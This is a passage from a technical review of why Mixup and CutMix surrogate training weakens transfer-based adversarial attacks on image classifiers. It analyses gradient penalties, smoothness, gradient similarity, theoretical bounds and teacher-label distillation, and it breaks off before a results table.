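Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, extended the expansion to any method that combines two images with a mask. The first term, $R_1$, is the same for all of them. The other two depend on a coefficient for each pair of pixels $j$ and $k$:

$$a_{jk} = \mathbb{E}_M\big[(1-M_j)(1-M_k)\big],$$

where $M_j$ is the mask's value at pixel $j$. In the gradient penalty, $a_{jk}$ multiplies the product of the output's derivatives at the two pixels.

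For Mixup, the mask has the same value everywhere, so $a_{jk} = (1-\lambda)^2$ for every pair of pixels. For CutMix, $a_{jk}$ is the probability that the pasted rectangle covers both pixels. With $\lambda = 0.75$, as in the earlier example of a 16 by 16 patch in a 32 by 32 image, Mixup's coefficient is 0.0625. If the patch is equally likely to cover each pixel, CutMix's coefficient is 0.25 for a pixel paired with itself, slightly less for neighbours, and zero for pixels at least 16 rows or columns apart, because no patch can cover both.

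CutMix should therefore restrain the gradient most strongly over short distances. Park and colleagues looked for this pattern in networks trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They multiplied the output's derivatives at pairs of pixels and compared the largest products at each separation. The CutMix network had smaller products at short separations, as predicted. They measured input gradients directly but normalised the results, which are therefore better evidence of the gradient's spatial pattern than of its overall size.

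The approximation is harder to justify for CutMix than for Mixup, because a pasted pixel takes on its full value from the other image, however small the patch. Park and colleagues also tested their approximation on the two-moons data, where each "image" has only two coordinates and a patch replaces one or both of them.

### A one-dimensional illustration

A made-up example shows how Mixup can flatten a network in one place and make it more curved in another. Suppose every "image" is a single number, with class 0 at $x=-1$ and class 1 at $x=+1$, and training mixes only pairs from opposite classes. Mixing a pair with weight $\lambda$ on class 1 gives the input $x = 2\lambda - 1$ and a label with weight $\lambda = (1+x)/2$ on class 1. The ideal network therefore assigns class 1 the probability $(1+x)/2$, a straight line from 0 to 1. Including pairs from the same class wouldn't change this, because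 mixing them only reproduces the two original points.

For comparison, take a logistic model with slope 10, whose probability for class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-10x})$. Standard training on these two points would keep increasing the slope for as long as it ran, so 10 is an arbitrary stopping point. For an input with true class 1, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{mix}}(x) = -\log\frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad L_{\text{logistic}}(x) = \log(1+e^{-10x}).$$

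The table gives each loss's gradient size and curvature (second derivative) at the decision boundary, halfway to the data point, and at the data point.

| Input $x$ | Mixup gradient | Logistic gradient | Mixup curvature | Logistic curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 1 (data point) | 0.5 | 0.00045 | 0.25 | 0.0045 |

The Mixup model's loss is much flatter than the logistic model's at the boundary, but at the data point its gradient is about 1,100 times as large and its curvature about 55 times as large. The logistic model gives the correct class a probability close to 1 at the data point, so its loss is almost zero there and hardly changes nearby. That probability instead drops steeply close to the boundary.

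The example also reconciles the gradient penalty with the larger gradients at the data. The penalty applies to the output $f$, whereas an attack follows the gradient of the loss, which for two classes is

$$\nabla_x L = (p-y)\,\nabla f(x).$$

At $x = 0.5$, the Mixup output has a slope of 2.67, compared with 10 for the logistic model. But the Mixup probability is 0.75 and the logistic probability is 0.993, so the factor $p-y$ is about 37 times as large in magnitude for Mixup. Mixup's loss gradient is therefore ten times as large, even though its output has a gentler slope.

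Real training won't always reach this ideal. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives an example where Mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, and mild conditions under which it succeeds. Mixup succeeds in the illustration because the straight line gives both data points their correct labels with certainty.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) considers a related case with noisy labels, where a quarter of the inputs at $-1$ and three quarters of those at $+1$ belong to the positive class. Without Mixup, the best-fitting logistic model has a finite slope of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. At that slope the Mixup loss increases with the slope, so the slope that minimises it is smaller.

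Experiments on CIFAR-10 match the illustration at points away from the data. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues measured the norm of the model's input gradient at blends of two training images and found it smaller with Mixup than with standard training. Their measurements don't cover unmixed images, where an attack begins.

### Gradient size does not matter to a sign attack

FGSM and PGD, in the form used in these transfer experiments, follow only the sign of each gradient component. For any positive number $c$,

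$$\mathrm{sign}(c\,\nabla_x L) = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Dividing the gradient by a thousand leaves every step of the attack unchanged, as does dividing it by a positive factor that varies between images or steps. In the two-class formula above, the network's certainty affects the gradient only through $p-y$, a single number whose sign depends on the label. For a given label, the attack's direction therefore depends only on $\nabla f$.

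With more classes, certainty can have some influence. If $z_k$ is the network's output for class $k$ before conversion to probabilities, the loss gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla z_k(x).$$

A network that spreads its remaining probability differently among the wrong classes weights their gradients differently in this sum, which can change the sum's direction. Making the whole gradient smaller can't account for this, because it leaves the direction the same.

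A training method can therefore affect a sign attack by changing the gradient's direction at the original image, by changing how that direction varies along the attack's path, or by making the gradient too small for the computer to represent accurately. The last problem would normally be worse for a very confident network, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1. If the logistic model in the illustration had a slope of 18, its computed gradient at the data point would be zero and the attack couldn't start from there. The Mixup model's gradient of 0.5 is large enough to avoid this problem.

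Training surrogates with explicit gradient penalties tests more directly whether flatter gradients reduce transfer. Yechao Zhang and colleagues trained some surrogates with a penalty on the loss's input gradient and others with a penalty on the gradients of the network's outputs. The second penalty is closer to $R_2$. They also used adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. All three methods made the surrogates smoother. The table gives untargeted success rates (%) at 8/255, with a ResNet-50 target for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 target for ImageNette.

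| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 42.7 |
| Penalty on the loss's gradient | 96.0 | 85.6 |
| Penalty on the outputs' gradients | 94.1 | 87.0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 | 68.7 |
| Mixup (0.9) | 31.3 | 12.0 |
| CutMix (0.9) | 19.5 | 9.3 |

If Mixup and CutMix acted mainly as general gradient penalties, their surrogates should have transferred better than the standard ones. The particular penalties that mixing imposes could still harm transfer. An explicit penalty restrains the gradient in every direction, while Mixup's penalty covers only the directions in which training images vary, and CutMix's depends on the distance between pixels. These differences could harm transfer by changing the gradient's direction rather than by flattening it.

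### Measured smoothness

Yechao Zhang and colleagues define a surrogate's smoothness using the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. They average this matrix's largest eigenvalue over a sample of unmixed images. A smaller average means a smoother surrogate, because the input gradient changes less as the pixels change.

On CIFAR-10, Mixup and CutMix mostly made the surrogates less smooth, but the effect didn't grow steadily with the mixing probability. On ImageNette, the results were erratic and differed widely between training runs. These findings contradict a simple reading of the theory, that mixing makes the surrogate smoother at the data by penalising gradients and curvature. They fit the one-dimensional illustration, where Mixup increases curvature at the data and reduces it at the boundary.

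The arithmetic for a two-class ReLU network suggests why this can happen. Away from the joins between linear pieces, the largest eigenvalue is

$$p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

In a hypothetical case where a standard network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and a Mixup network gives it 0.9, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 900 times as large for Mixup. The slope of the Mixup network's output would have to be 30 times smaller to cancel this out. A modest drop in certainty can therefore outweigh a considerable flattening of the output.

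Lower smoothness could help explain the transfer loss on CIFAR-10. Across all the surrogates in the study, smoother ones tended to have higher success rates, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 to 0.63 on ImageNette. For all four CIFAR-10 targets, the correlation was higher at larger budgets. Yechao Zhang and colleagues reason that a larger budget moves the image further from its starting point, so the initial direction is useful only if the gradient stays fairly constant along the way.

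But smoothness can't be the whole explanation. On ImageNette, transfer reliably fell with light mixing compared with standard training, and fell further with heavy mixing, while smoothness followed no clear pattern. Label smoothing, which replaces each label with a less certain one, made surrogates smoother on both datasets but still reduced transfer. In most comparisons, transfer success correlated more closely with gradient similarity (how closely the surrogate's and target's gradients align in direction) than with smoothness.

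The eigenvalue is also poorly suited to a sign attack, because it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a surrogate's loss by 0.001 would make the surrogate a thousand times smoother by this definition but leave every PGD step unchanged. A better measure might divide the curvature by the size of the gradient. At the data point in the illustration, this ratio is 0.5 for Mixup and about 10 for the logistic model, which reverses their ranking by eigenvalue. Some of the measured difference in smoothness between surrogates may reflect how certain they are, which affects the attack less than a change in the gradient's direction.

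### Does PGD fail on mixing surrogates?

If the gradient's direction changes quickly along the path, PGD could miss a better perturbation within the budget. A stronger or different attack should then recover some of the lost transfer. Yechao Zhang and colleagues repeated their untargeted experiments with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The table compares percentage success rates at 16/255 on the same two targets as before.

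| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNette, PGD | ImageNette, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.8 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Mixup (0.1) | 76.6 | 73.1 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| Mixup (0.9) | 49.9 | 64.1 | 29.2 | 27.3 |
| CutMix (0.1) | 63.3 | 64.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CutMix (0.9) | 29.4 | 44.4 | 18.3 | 16.9 |

On CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack instead of PGD raises the success rate by 14.2 points for heavy Mixup and 15.0 points for heavy CutMix. The error bars on the four underlying rates are at most 1.6 points, and the gains on the other three CIFAR-10 targets range from 11 to 19 points. PGD therefore failed to find perturbations that would have transferred better.

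The gap to the standard surrogate narrows by more than this, from 42.9 to 19.1 points for Mixup and from 63.4 to 38.8 for CutMix. However, 9.6 points of each reduction come from AutoAttack doing worse than PGD on the standard surrogate, probably because AutoAttack is designed to fool the model under attack on as many images as possible, which doesn't require pushing each image far past the boundary. An attacker would use whichever attack suits the surrogate, so the fairer comparison uses PGD on the standard surrogate and AutoAttack on the others. The gaps are then 28.7 points for Mixup and 48.4 for CutMix. On this comparison, PGD's failure explains about a third of the original Mixup loss and a quarter of the CutMix loss.

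This partial explanation applies only at the largest budget. At 8/255 on the same CIFAR-10 target, AutoAttack adds only 2.5 points for heavy Mixup and 2.4 for heavy CutMix. The gap still narrows considerably, but mostly because the standard surrogate's rate falls from 79.9% to 62.9%. Looking only at the gaps would therefore exaggerate the importance of PGD's failure.

On ImageNette, switching from PGD to AutoAttack doesn't narrow the gap for heavily mixed surrogates. At 16/255, AutoAttack does slightly worse than PGD on both of them against all four targets, while it raises the standard surrogate's average rate from 59.1% to 60.3%. The light Mixup surrogate gains 7.2 points against DenseNet-121, but the surrogates with the greatest loss gain nothing. If AutoAttack is a fair test, PGD isn't simply failing to find good perturbations on these networks.

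AutoAttack's gain on CIFAR-10 could come from fooling the surrogate more often, which a successful transfer also requires, or from finding directions that suit the target better. Yechao Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each surrogate was fooled, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

### Decision margins and boundary thickness

Changing how a network's probabilities vary doesn't necessarily move its decision boundary. In the one-dimensional illustration, both models' predicted class changes at $x=0$, so the decision margin from either data point is 1. But the Mixup model's probabilities change more gradually. Its probability for class 1 is between 0.1 and 0.9 over an interval of length 1.6, compared with a length of 0.44 for the logistic model.

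*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) studies boundary thickness, the length of the part of a line segment between two points where the difference between two classes' probabilities lies within a chosen range. The paper proves that for two classes, a function that reaches the minimum Mixup loss also has the greatest possible worst-case thickness. The proof assumes that such a function exists, and an approximate solution may not have the same property. In the paper's experiments, Mixup consistently produced thicker boundaries than ordinary training.

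Thickness and margin can vary independently, so this result doesn't show that Mixup pushes the boundary away from the images. Eghbalzadeh and colleagues propose a measure more closely related to the margin, "decision-function roughness", which is the share of random points at a fixed distance from an image that the network classifies differently from the image. But random points are a poor way to detect the nearest boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random step typically moves only about 1/55 of its length towards a flat boundary, whereas an attack moves directly towards it.

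Yechao Zhang and colleagues correlate transfer success with the surrogate's accuracy, fooling rate, smoothness and gradient similarity. Their analysis doesn't include decision margins, boundary thickness or the size of the input gradient, so it can't show whether surrogates with larger margins transfer worse.

The transfer success rates still make larger margins an unlikely main cause. With a larger margin, it takes a bigger perturbation to fool the surrogate, which could reduce transfer at small budgets. Raising the budget in proportion should then restore transfer, especially since a bigger perturbation also disrupts the target more. But on CIFAR-10, the heavy CutMix surrogate transfers less well than the standard one even with four times the budget, so larger margins alone could explain the loss only if CutMix had increased them more than fourfold.

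## Do the surrogate's gradients point away from those of the targets?

Mixup and CutMix leave the surrogate's input gradients almost at right angles to those of a normally trained target. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between them is 0.141 with standard training, about 0.035 with Mixup and about 0.036 with CutMix. This drop is the best-supported explanation for the lost transfer, and for heavy Mixup it may roughly match the size of the loss. But it can't explain why CutMix reduces transfer more than Mixup does, and the evidence that it causes the loss is mostly correlational.

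### What gradient similarity measures

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so it harms the target only to the extent that the same direction raises the target's loss. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed this by treating the loss as linear near the image. Write $L_F$ for the surrogate's loss and $L_G$ for the target's. If the attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

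$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_G\|_2\,S(x), \qquad S(x)=\frac{\nabla_x L_F\cdot\nabla_x L_G}{\|\nabla_x L_F\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L_G\|_2}.$$

$S(x)$ is the gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the attacker's step would lower the target's loss. The best step of the same length would raise the target's loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L_G\|_2$, so $S(x)$ is the share of that maximum the attacker achieves. It doesn't measure the maximum itself, which depends on the target's gradients.

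Two studies from 2018 link gradient alignment to transfer, though neither result concerns Mixup or CutMix. Demontis and colleagues tested classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, and found that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients aligned more closely with the target's. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* reported that the cosine similarity between gradients almost perfectly predicted transfer between different arrangements of one defence.

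The formula also measures the step by its Euclidean length, whereas FGSM and PGD cap the change to each pixel separately and use only the signs of the gradient. The cosine is therefore only an approximate guide to even the first step of those attacks.

### The size of the drop

Yechao Zhang and colleagues measured gradient similarity on CIFAR-10 between ResNet-18 surrogates and a VGG16 target with standard training. The table shows these figures alongside the untargeted success rates of PGD against the same kind of target at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't give the mixing probability used for the similarity figures, so the table shows success rates for the lightest and heaviest settings. Cutout augmentation blanks out a random region of each image and keeps the image's label.

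| Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | Success, lightest setting (%) | Success, heaviest setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1 | 27.6 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 37.6 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9 | 53.1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

A cosine of 0.141 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, and 0.035 to about 88 degrees, so even the standard surrogate's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. An average of 0.141 is therefore far more than chance would produce. The average cosines for the Mixup and CutMix surrogates are about a quarter as large.

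If the loss were linear, a surrogate with a quarter of the gradient similarity would need four times the perturbation budget to raise the target's loss by the same amount. As a rough check, the standard surrogate succeeds against VGG16 42.3% of the time at 4/255, while at 16/255 the heavy Mixup surrogate succeeds 49.1% of the time and the heavy CutMix surrogate 28.6%. The lower similarity therefore predicts roughly the right drop in success for heavy Mixup and too small a drop for heavy CutMix. This assumes that the similarity figures describe heavily mixed surrogates. If they describe lightly mixed ones, which succeed 75.2% (Mixup) and 60.2% (CutMix) of the time at 16/255, similarity predicts too large a drop for both.

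Whichever setting the figures describe, Mixup and CutMix surrogates have almost the same gradient similarity to the targets, but CutMix transfers about 12 points worse at 8/255. Something other than the average angle between the gradients at the original image must explain the difference.

A surrogate can also improve with almost no change in similarity. The penalty on the loss's gradient, which makes surrogates smoother, left similarity at 0.139, almost the same as with standard training, but raised success against VGG16 to 93.2%. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reached 94.1% with a similarity of 0.196.

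Yechao Zhang and colleagues also measured gradient similarity between surrogates and several targets at all five mixing probabilities, with three training runs at each. Mixup and CutMix reduced similarity substantially on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and stronger mixing generally reduced it more. On ImageNette, mixing had no consistent effect on smoothness, so similarity is a better candidate for explaining mixing's effect on transfer there.

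### The distribution-shift hypothesis

Yechao Zhang and colleagues propose that the gradients diverge because the surrogate and the target learn from different data. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary images and labels, and $D'$ the distribution after augmentation. Their hypothesis is that if $D'$ is far enough from $D$, a surrogate trained on $D'$ will probably be less similar to a target trained on $D$ than a surrogate trained on $D$ would be:

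$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[S(F_{D'},G_D)\big] < \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[S(F_D,G_D)\big].$$

The idea came from adversarial training. As the researchers enlarged the training perturbations, the surrogates became smoother, but their gradients gradually turned away from the targets'. The researchers reasoned that larger perturbations push more training images away from the region that natural photographs occupy. Mixup and CutMix also put unnatural images into the training set, and the mixing probability controls how many.

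*RobustBlack* (2024) offers some independent evidence, from adversarial training, that shared training can matter more than shared architecture. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even when the defended surrogates differed greatly from the targets in architecture and size.

However, the hypothesis can't predict which augmentation will do the most harm, because it doesn't specify how to measure the distance between $D$ and $D'$ or how much distance is enough. On ImageNette, the strongest Cutout setting could blank out about half of an image, yet similarity stayed close to that of standard training. Yechao Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is responsible, because a pretrained network may not forget what it learned from complete images. But the Mixup and CutMix surrogates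 also started from pretrained networks, and they still lost similarity. The researchers also suspect that changing the labels changes the gradients' direction more than changing the images does.

Gradient similarity can also change when the training data stays the same. SAM uses the ordinary images and labels, but it brought the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's than standard training did. Using different labels from the target's also doesn't always seem to make transfer worse. Dingcheng Yang and colleagues trained surrogates on teacher labels, the class probabilities from an already trained model, and attacks from these surrogates transferred better.

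Mixing could lower the cosine in at least two ways. It could change which features the surrogate relies on, so that its gradient consistently points somewhere else. The expansion of the Mixup loss makes this plausible, because it contains a gradient penalty that is stronger in some directions than in others. Mixing could also make the gradient noisier, so that the useful direction is still present but makes up a smaller share of the gradient.

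An experiment in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) suggests a way to test whether noise explains a Mixup surrogate's lower gradient similarity to its targets. Averaging a surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of an image increased its cosine similarity with the target's gradient, and using more copies increased it further. The experiment used 5,000 images and did not involve mixing. If averaging restored most of a Mixup surrogate's similarity, noise would be the more likely explanation. That result would also support the idea that Dingcheng Yang and colleagues' stronger attack narrowed the loss on ImageNet.

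### A lower bound on transfer

Zhuolin Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, connected gradient similarity to the probability of a successful transfer by proving a lower and an upper bound. They wanted to build groups of models that don't share adversarial examples. Yechao Zhang and colleagues restated the lower bound with a more local definition of smoothness. The form that follows from their proof is

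$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}} .$$

Here $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the two models' error rates on unaltered images, and the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image, not the average. The remaining two quantities are

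$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}L_F(x+\delta,y')-L_F(x,y)-\bar\sigma_F\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|_2},$$

$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}L_G(x+\delta,y')-L_G(x,y)+\bar\sigma_G\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

A perturbation that fools the surrogate must move a distance of at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient, and moving a distance of $c_G$ along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target. The curvatures $\bar\sigma_F$ and $\bar\sigma_G$ are the largest eigenvalues, over all images, of the second derivative of each model's loss. A smoother surrogate has a smaller $\bar\sigma_F$ and so a larger $c_F$, which raises the bound.

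The proof has four steps.

1. A transfer fails if either model misclassifies the original image or either model classifies the perturbed image correctly. The probability of success is therefore at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of these four events.
2. A second-order Taylor expansion turns "the attack fools the surrogate" into a statement about distance. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the perturbation has moved at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient.
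3. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $S$ are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. The distance moved along the target's gradient can therefore be at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ less than the distance moved along the surrogate's.
4. This puts a floor under the average distance moved along the target's gradient. An inequality of Markov's type then limits how often that distance can fall short of $c_G$.

To see whether the bound is informative, suppose that both models are perfectly accurate and the attack always fools the surrogate, so $\gamma_F=\gamma_G=\alpha=0$. Let the perturbation run entirely along the surrogate's gradient, which allows $c_F$ its largest possible value, $\epsilon$. Yechao Zhang and colleagues argue that $c_G$ is small, so set it to zero. The bound becomes

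$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge 1-\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}} .$$

At a similarity of 0.141, the square root is about 1.31 and the bound is −0.31. A probability can't be negative, so the bound gives no information. It becomes positive only when the similarity exceeds 0.5 on every image. The similarity would have to be about 0.96 to guarantee the 71.4% success rate observed against VGG16. The bound depends on the image with the lowest similarity, so using the average of 0.141 overstates it.

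The third step causes much of the slack. It allows for a perturbation that exploits the difference between the two gradients as fully as possible, which a perturbation crafted only on the surrogate is not optimized to do. A step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient moves $0.141\epsilon$ along the target's gradient, but the proof guarantees only $-0.31\epsilon$.

With everything else fixed, lower similarity therefore lowers the guaranteed success rate, but the actual rate could be anywhere above that. The bound also depends far too weakly on similarity to account for the measurements. Lowering the similarity from 0.141 to Mixup's 0.035 increases the square root by only 6%, from 1.31 to 1.39, while heavy Mixup cuts success against VGG16 by more than half.

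Zhuolin Yang and colleagues' upper bound is more relevant to whether dissimilar gradients prevent transfer. For a targeted attack, it is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\Big)-\beta\epsilon^2} .$$

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on unaltered images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen label, $B$ bounds the size of both models' gradients, $\beta$ bounds how quickly they change, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest similarity on any input. The bound applies only when the budget is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

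Lower similarity tightens this limit, but a large $\beta$ loosens it. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues explain that two models' decision boundaries can be very close together even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. Dissimilar gradients guarantee low transfer only if both models are also smooth. Mixup and CutMix mostly made surrogates less smooth on CIFAR-10, so this theorem is weak support for concluding that the surrogates' low similarity to the targets must prevent transfer there.

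### How well similarity predicts success

Yechao Zhang and colleagues also correlated transfer success with gradient similarity. The table compares it with the three surrogate properties already discussed. For each dataset, it gives the range of correlations over 12 combinations of target and perturbation budget.

| Property of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
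| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| How often the attack fools the surrogate | −0.03 to 0.20 | −0.16 to 0.15 |

Measured by squared correlation, gradient similarity alone accounts for 34% to 85% of the variance in transfer success. A linear regression on similarity and smoothness together accounts for 69% to 92%. Adding accuracy and the surrogate's fooling rate raises the figure by at most 5 percentage points.

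On CIFAR-10, gradient similarity matters most at small perturbation budgets. With DenseNet-121 as the target, the correlation between similarity and transfer success falls from 0.88 at 4/255 to 0.59 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rises from 0.42 to 0.70. At the largest budget, adding smoothness to the regression raises the explained variance from 34% to 77%.

These strong correlations pool surrogates from very different training methods, so they are weak evidence about Mixup and CutMix in particular. If every Mixup surrogate had a similarity near 0.035 whatever its mixing probability, while success rates ranged from 49% to 28%, they would all sit at the low end of the overall trend. They would then strengthen the pooled correlation even though similarity explained none of the differences among them. The measured similarity generally falls with heavier mixing,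 but Yechao Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for each training method.

They also don't report how far the mixing surrogates' success rates are from the regression's predictions. A regression that explains 90% of the variance overall can still be consistently wrong about one method. This is worth checking because Mixup and CutMix have nearly equal similarities, so the regression can predict different success rates for them only if their smoothness differs.

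The number of surrogates may also make the correlation look more precise than it is, because the surrogates aren't independent tests of it. Those trained by the same method at neighbouring strengths resemble one another, as do repeated runs at the same strength. Even a precise correlation wouldn't rule out that mixing damages some other property, and that this damage lowers both gradient similarity and transfer.

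### Does low similarity cause poor transfer?

The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so it can't by itself explain why a pair transfers well in one direction and badly in the other. In Yechao Zhang and colleagues' own data, the similarity between a standard surrogate and a Mixup-trained VGG16 is only 0.038, but the standard surrogate's untargeted attacks fool that target 69.3% of the time, so a cosine near zero doesn't rule out frequent transfer. In the other direction, heavy Mixup surrogates fool a standard VGG16 at most 49.1% of the time, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The size of the difference is uncertain because they don't give the budget for the 69.3% figure or the strength of the target's Mixup training.

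Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer a possible reason in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They found that the adversarial examples around an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. Different models' decision boundaries also lie close together in arbitrary directions, so a perturbation can cross both boundaries without following the target's gradient. On this account, mixing might harm transfer by taking the attack out of the shared space, and the drop in cosine similarity would be a symptom of that.

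*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that gradient similarity was strongly associated with transfer for every surrogate and target tested, and that both rose sharply after epoch 30. But transfer later declined, often without an appreciable drop in similarity, and the paper concludes that other factors are involved.

Measuring gradient similarity only at the original image may miss differences that appear later in an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked gradients through iterative FGSM and found that the surrogate's and target's gradients could increasingly diverge after the first few steps. Two surrogates whose gradients are equally similar to the target's at the original image could therefore have different attack success rates. This might explain why attacks transfer worse from surrogates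 trained with CutMix than from those trained with Mixup, although the paper tested neither method.

Jiang and Chen (2026) directly compared the two ways of measuring similarity in *The Scissors Effect*. They studied transfer attacks that randomly resize and pad the image at each step, a common addition, on surrogates with standard or adversarial training. For eight surrogate–target pairs on ImageNet, they tested whether a change in alignment could identify the images on which resizing changed the attack's outcome. They measured alignment as the cosine between the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients, which suits a sign attack.

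Alignment at the original image didn't distinguish these images from the others in any of the eight pairs. Average alignment over the ten attack steps did in all eight, but the median correlation was only 0.22, or about 5% of the variance. A measure of how close the target came to changing its prediction along the path did better, at 0.34, or about 12%. These results concern changes in the attack on individual images, so they don't contradict the strong correlations between average similarity and average success across surrogates. They do suggest that, for Mixup and CutMix surrogates, it would be better to measure similarity along the attack's path than at the original image.

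Two other studies found that higher similarity didn't bring better transfer, but neither used photographs. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which attacks radar systems, the method whose cosine similarity was higher for most of the attack transferred less well. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment and damage across its pairs of different models (0.20, p = 0.70). This is weak evidence against a link between similarity and transfer. Those figures imply only about six pairs, and the paper later attributes part of the pattern it was trying to explain to a poorly fitted surrogate.

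Research on defences provides the closest thing to a causal test. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained networks to classify accurately while keeping their gradients at right angles to those of a reference network. Among networks of similar architecture, transfer fell as the gradients became less similar. This supports a causal role for gradient similarity, though the extra training objective could have changed other properties of the networks.

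*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that perpendicular gradients don't stop an attacker who can inspect both models, because a step along the average of the two gradients raises both losses, though the attacker needs a larger perturbation. This matters less for transfer attacks, since an attacker who can't see the target can't compute the average.

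To test whether Mixup and CutMix weaken transfer by changing the direction of the surrogate's gradients, an attacker could train a surrogate with either method and add a penalty that keeps its gradients close to those of a second network with standard training. If its gradients then matched an unseen target's as well as a standard surrogate's do, but its attacks still transferred worse, the change in direction could not be the main cause of the weaker transfer.

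## Is the harm done by the mixed images or by the mixed labels?

Mixed images don't have to harm transfer. Dingcheng Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CutMix images from ImageNet, using either the usual area-weighted labels or teacher labels, which are the class probabilities that an already trained model assigns to each mixed image. Averaged over nine targets, attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time with area-weighted labels and 78.3% with teacher labels, compared with 60.4% for a standard surrogate. The labels are therefore the more likely source of the harm. But teacher labels can also improve a surrogate trained on unmixed images, so the comparison probably overstates the damage that area-weighted labels do.

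### Training a surrogate on teacher labels

Knowledge distillation means training one network on the outputs of another, and engineers mostly use it to compress large networks into small ones. The outputs contain information that a single correct label lacks, such as which handwritten 2s look a little like 3s. Researchers call this information "dark knowledge", and Dingcheng Yang and colleagues call a surrogate trained on it a dark surrogate model.

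In their main experiments, the teacher is a network with standard training and the same architecture as the surrogate. Its weights stay fixed. The surrogate starts from random weights, and each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training images and apply CutMix to each, giving mixed images $\tilde{x}$.
2. Run the teacher on each $\tilde{x}$ to get its class probabilities $q_k(\tilde{x})$.
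3. Run the surrogate on the same $\tilde{x}$ to get its own probabilities $p_k(\tilde{x})$.
4. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the two, $-\sum_k q_k(\tilde{x})\log p_k(\tilde{x})$.

The dataset's labels influence the surrogate only through the teacher, which learned from them. The loss does not use the area shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Ordinary CutMix training differs only in step 2, where it uses the area-weighted label instead.

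The averages below, in percent, come from the success rates reported for each target. The attack is TI-DI-MI-TG with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

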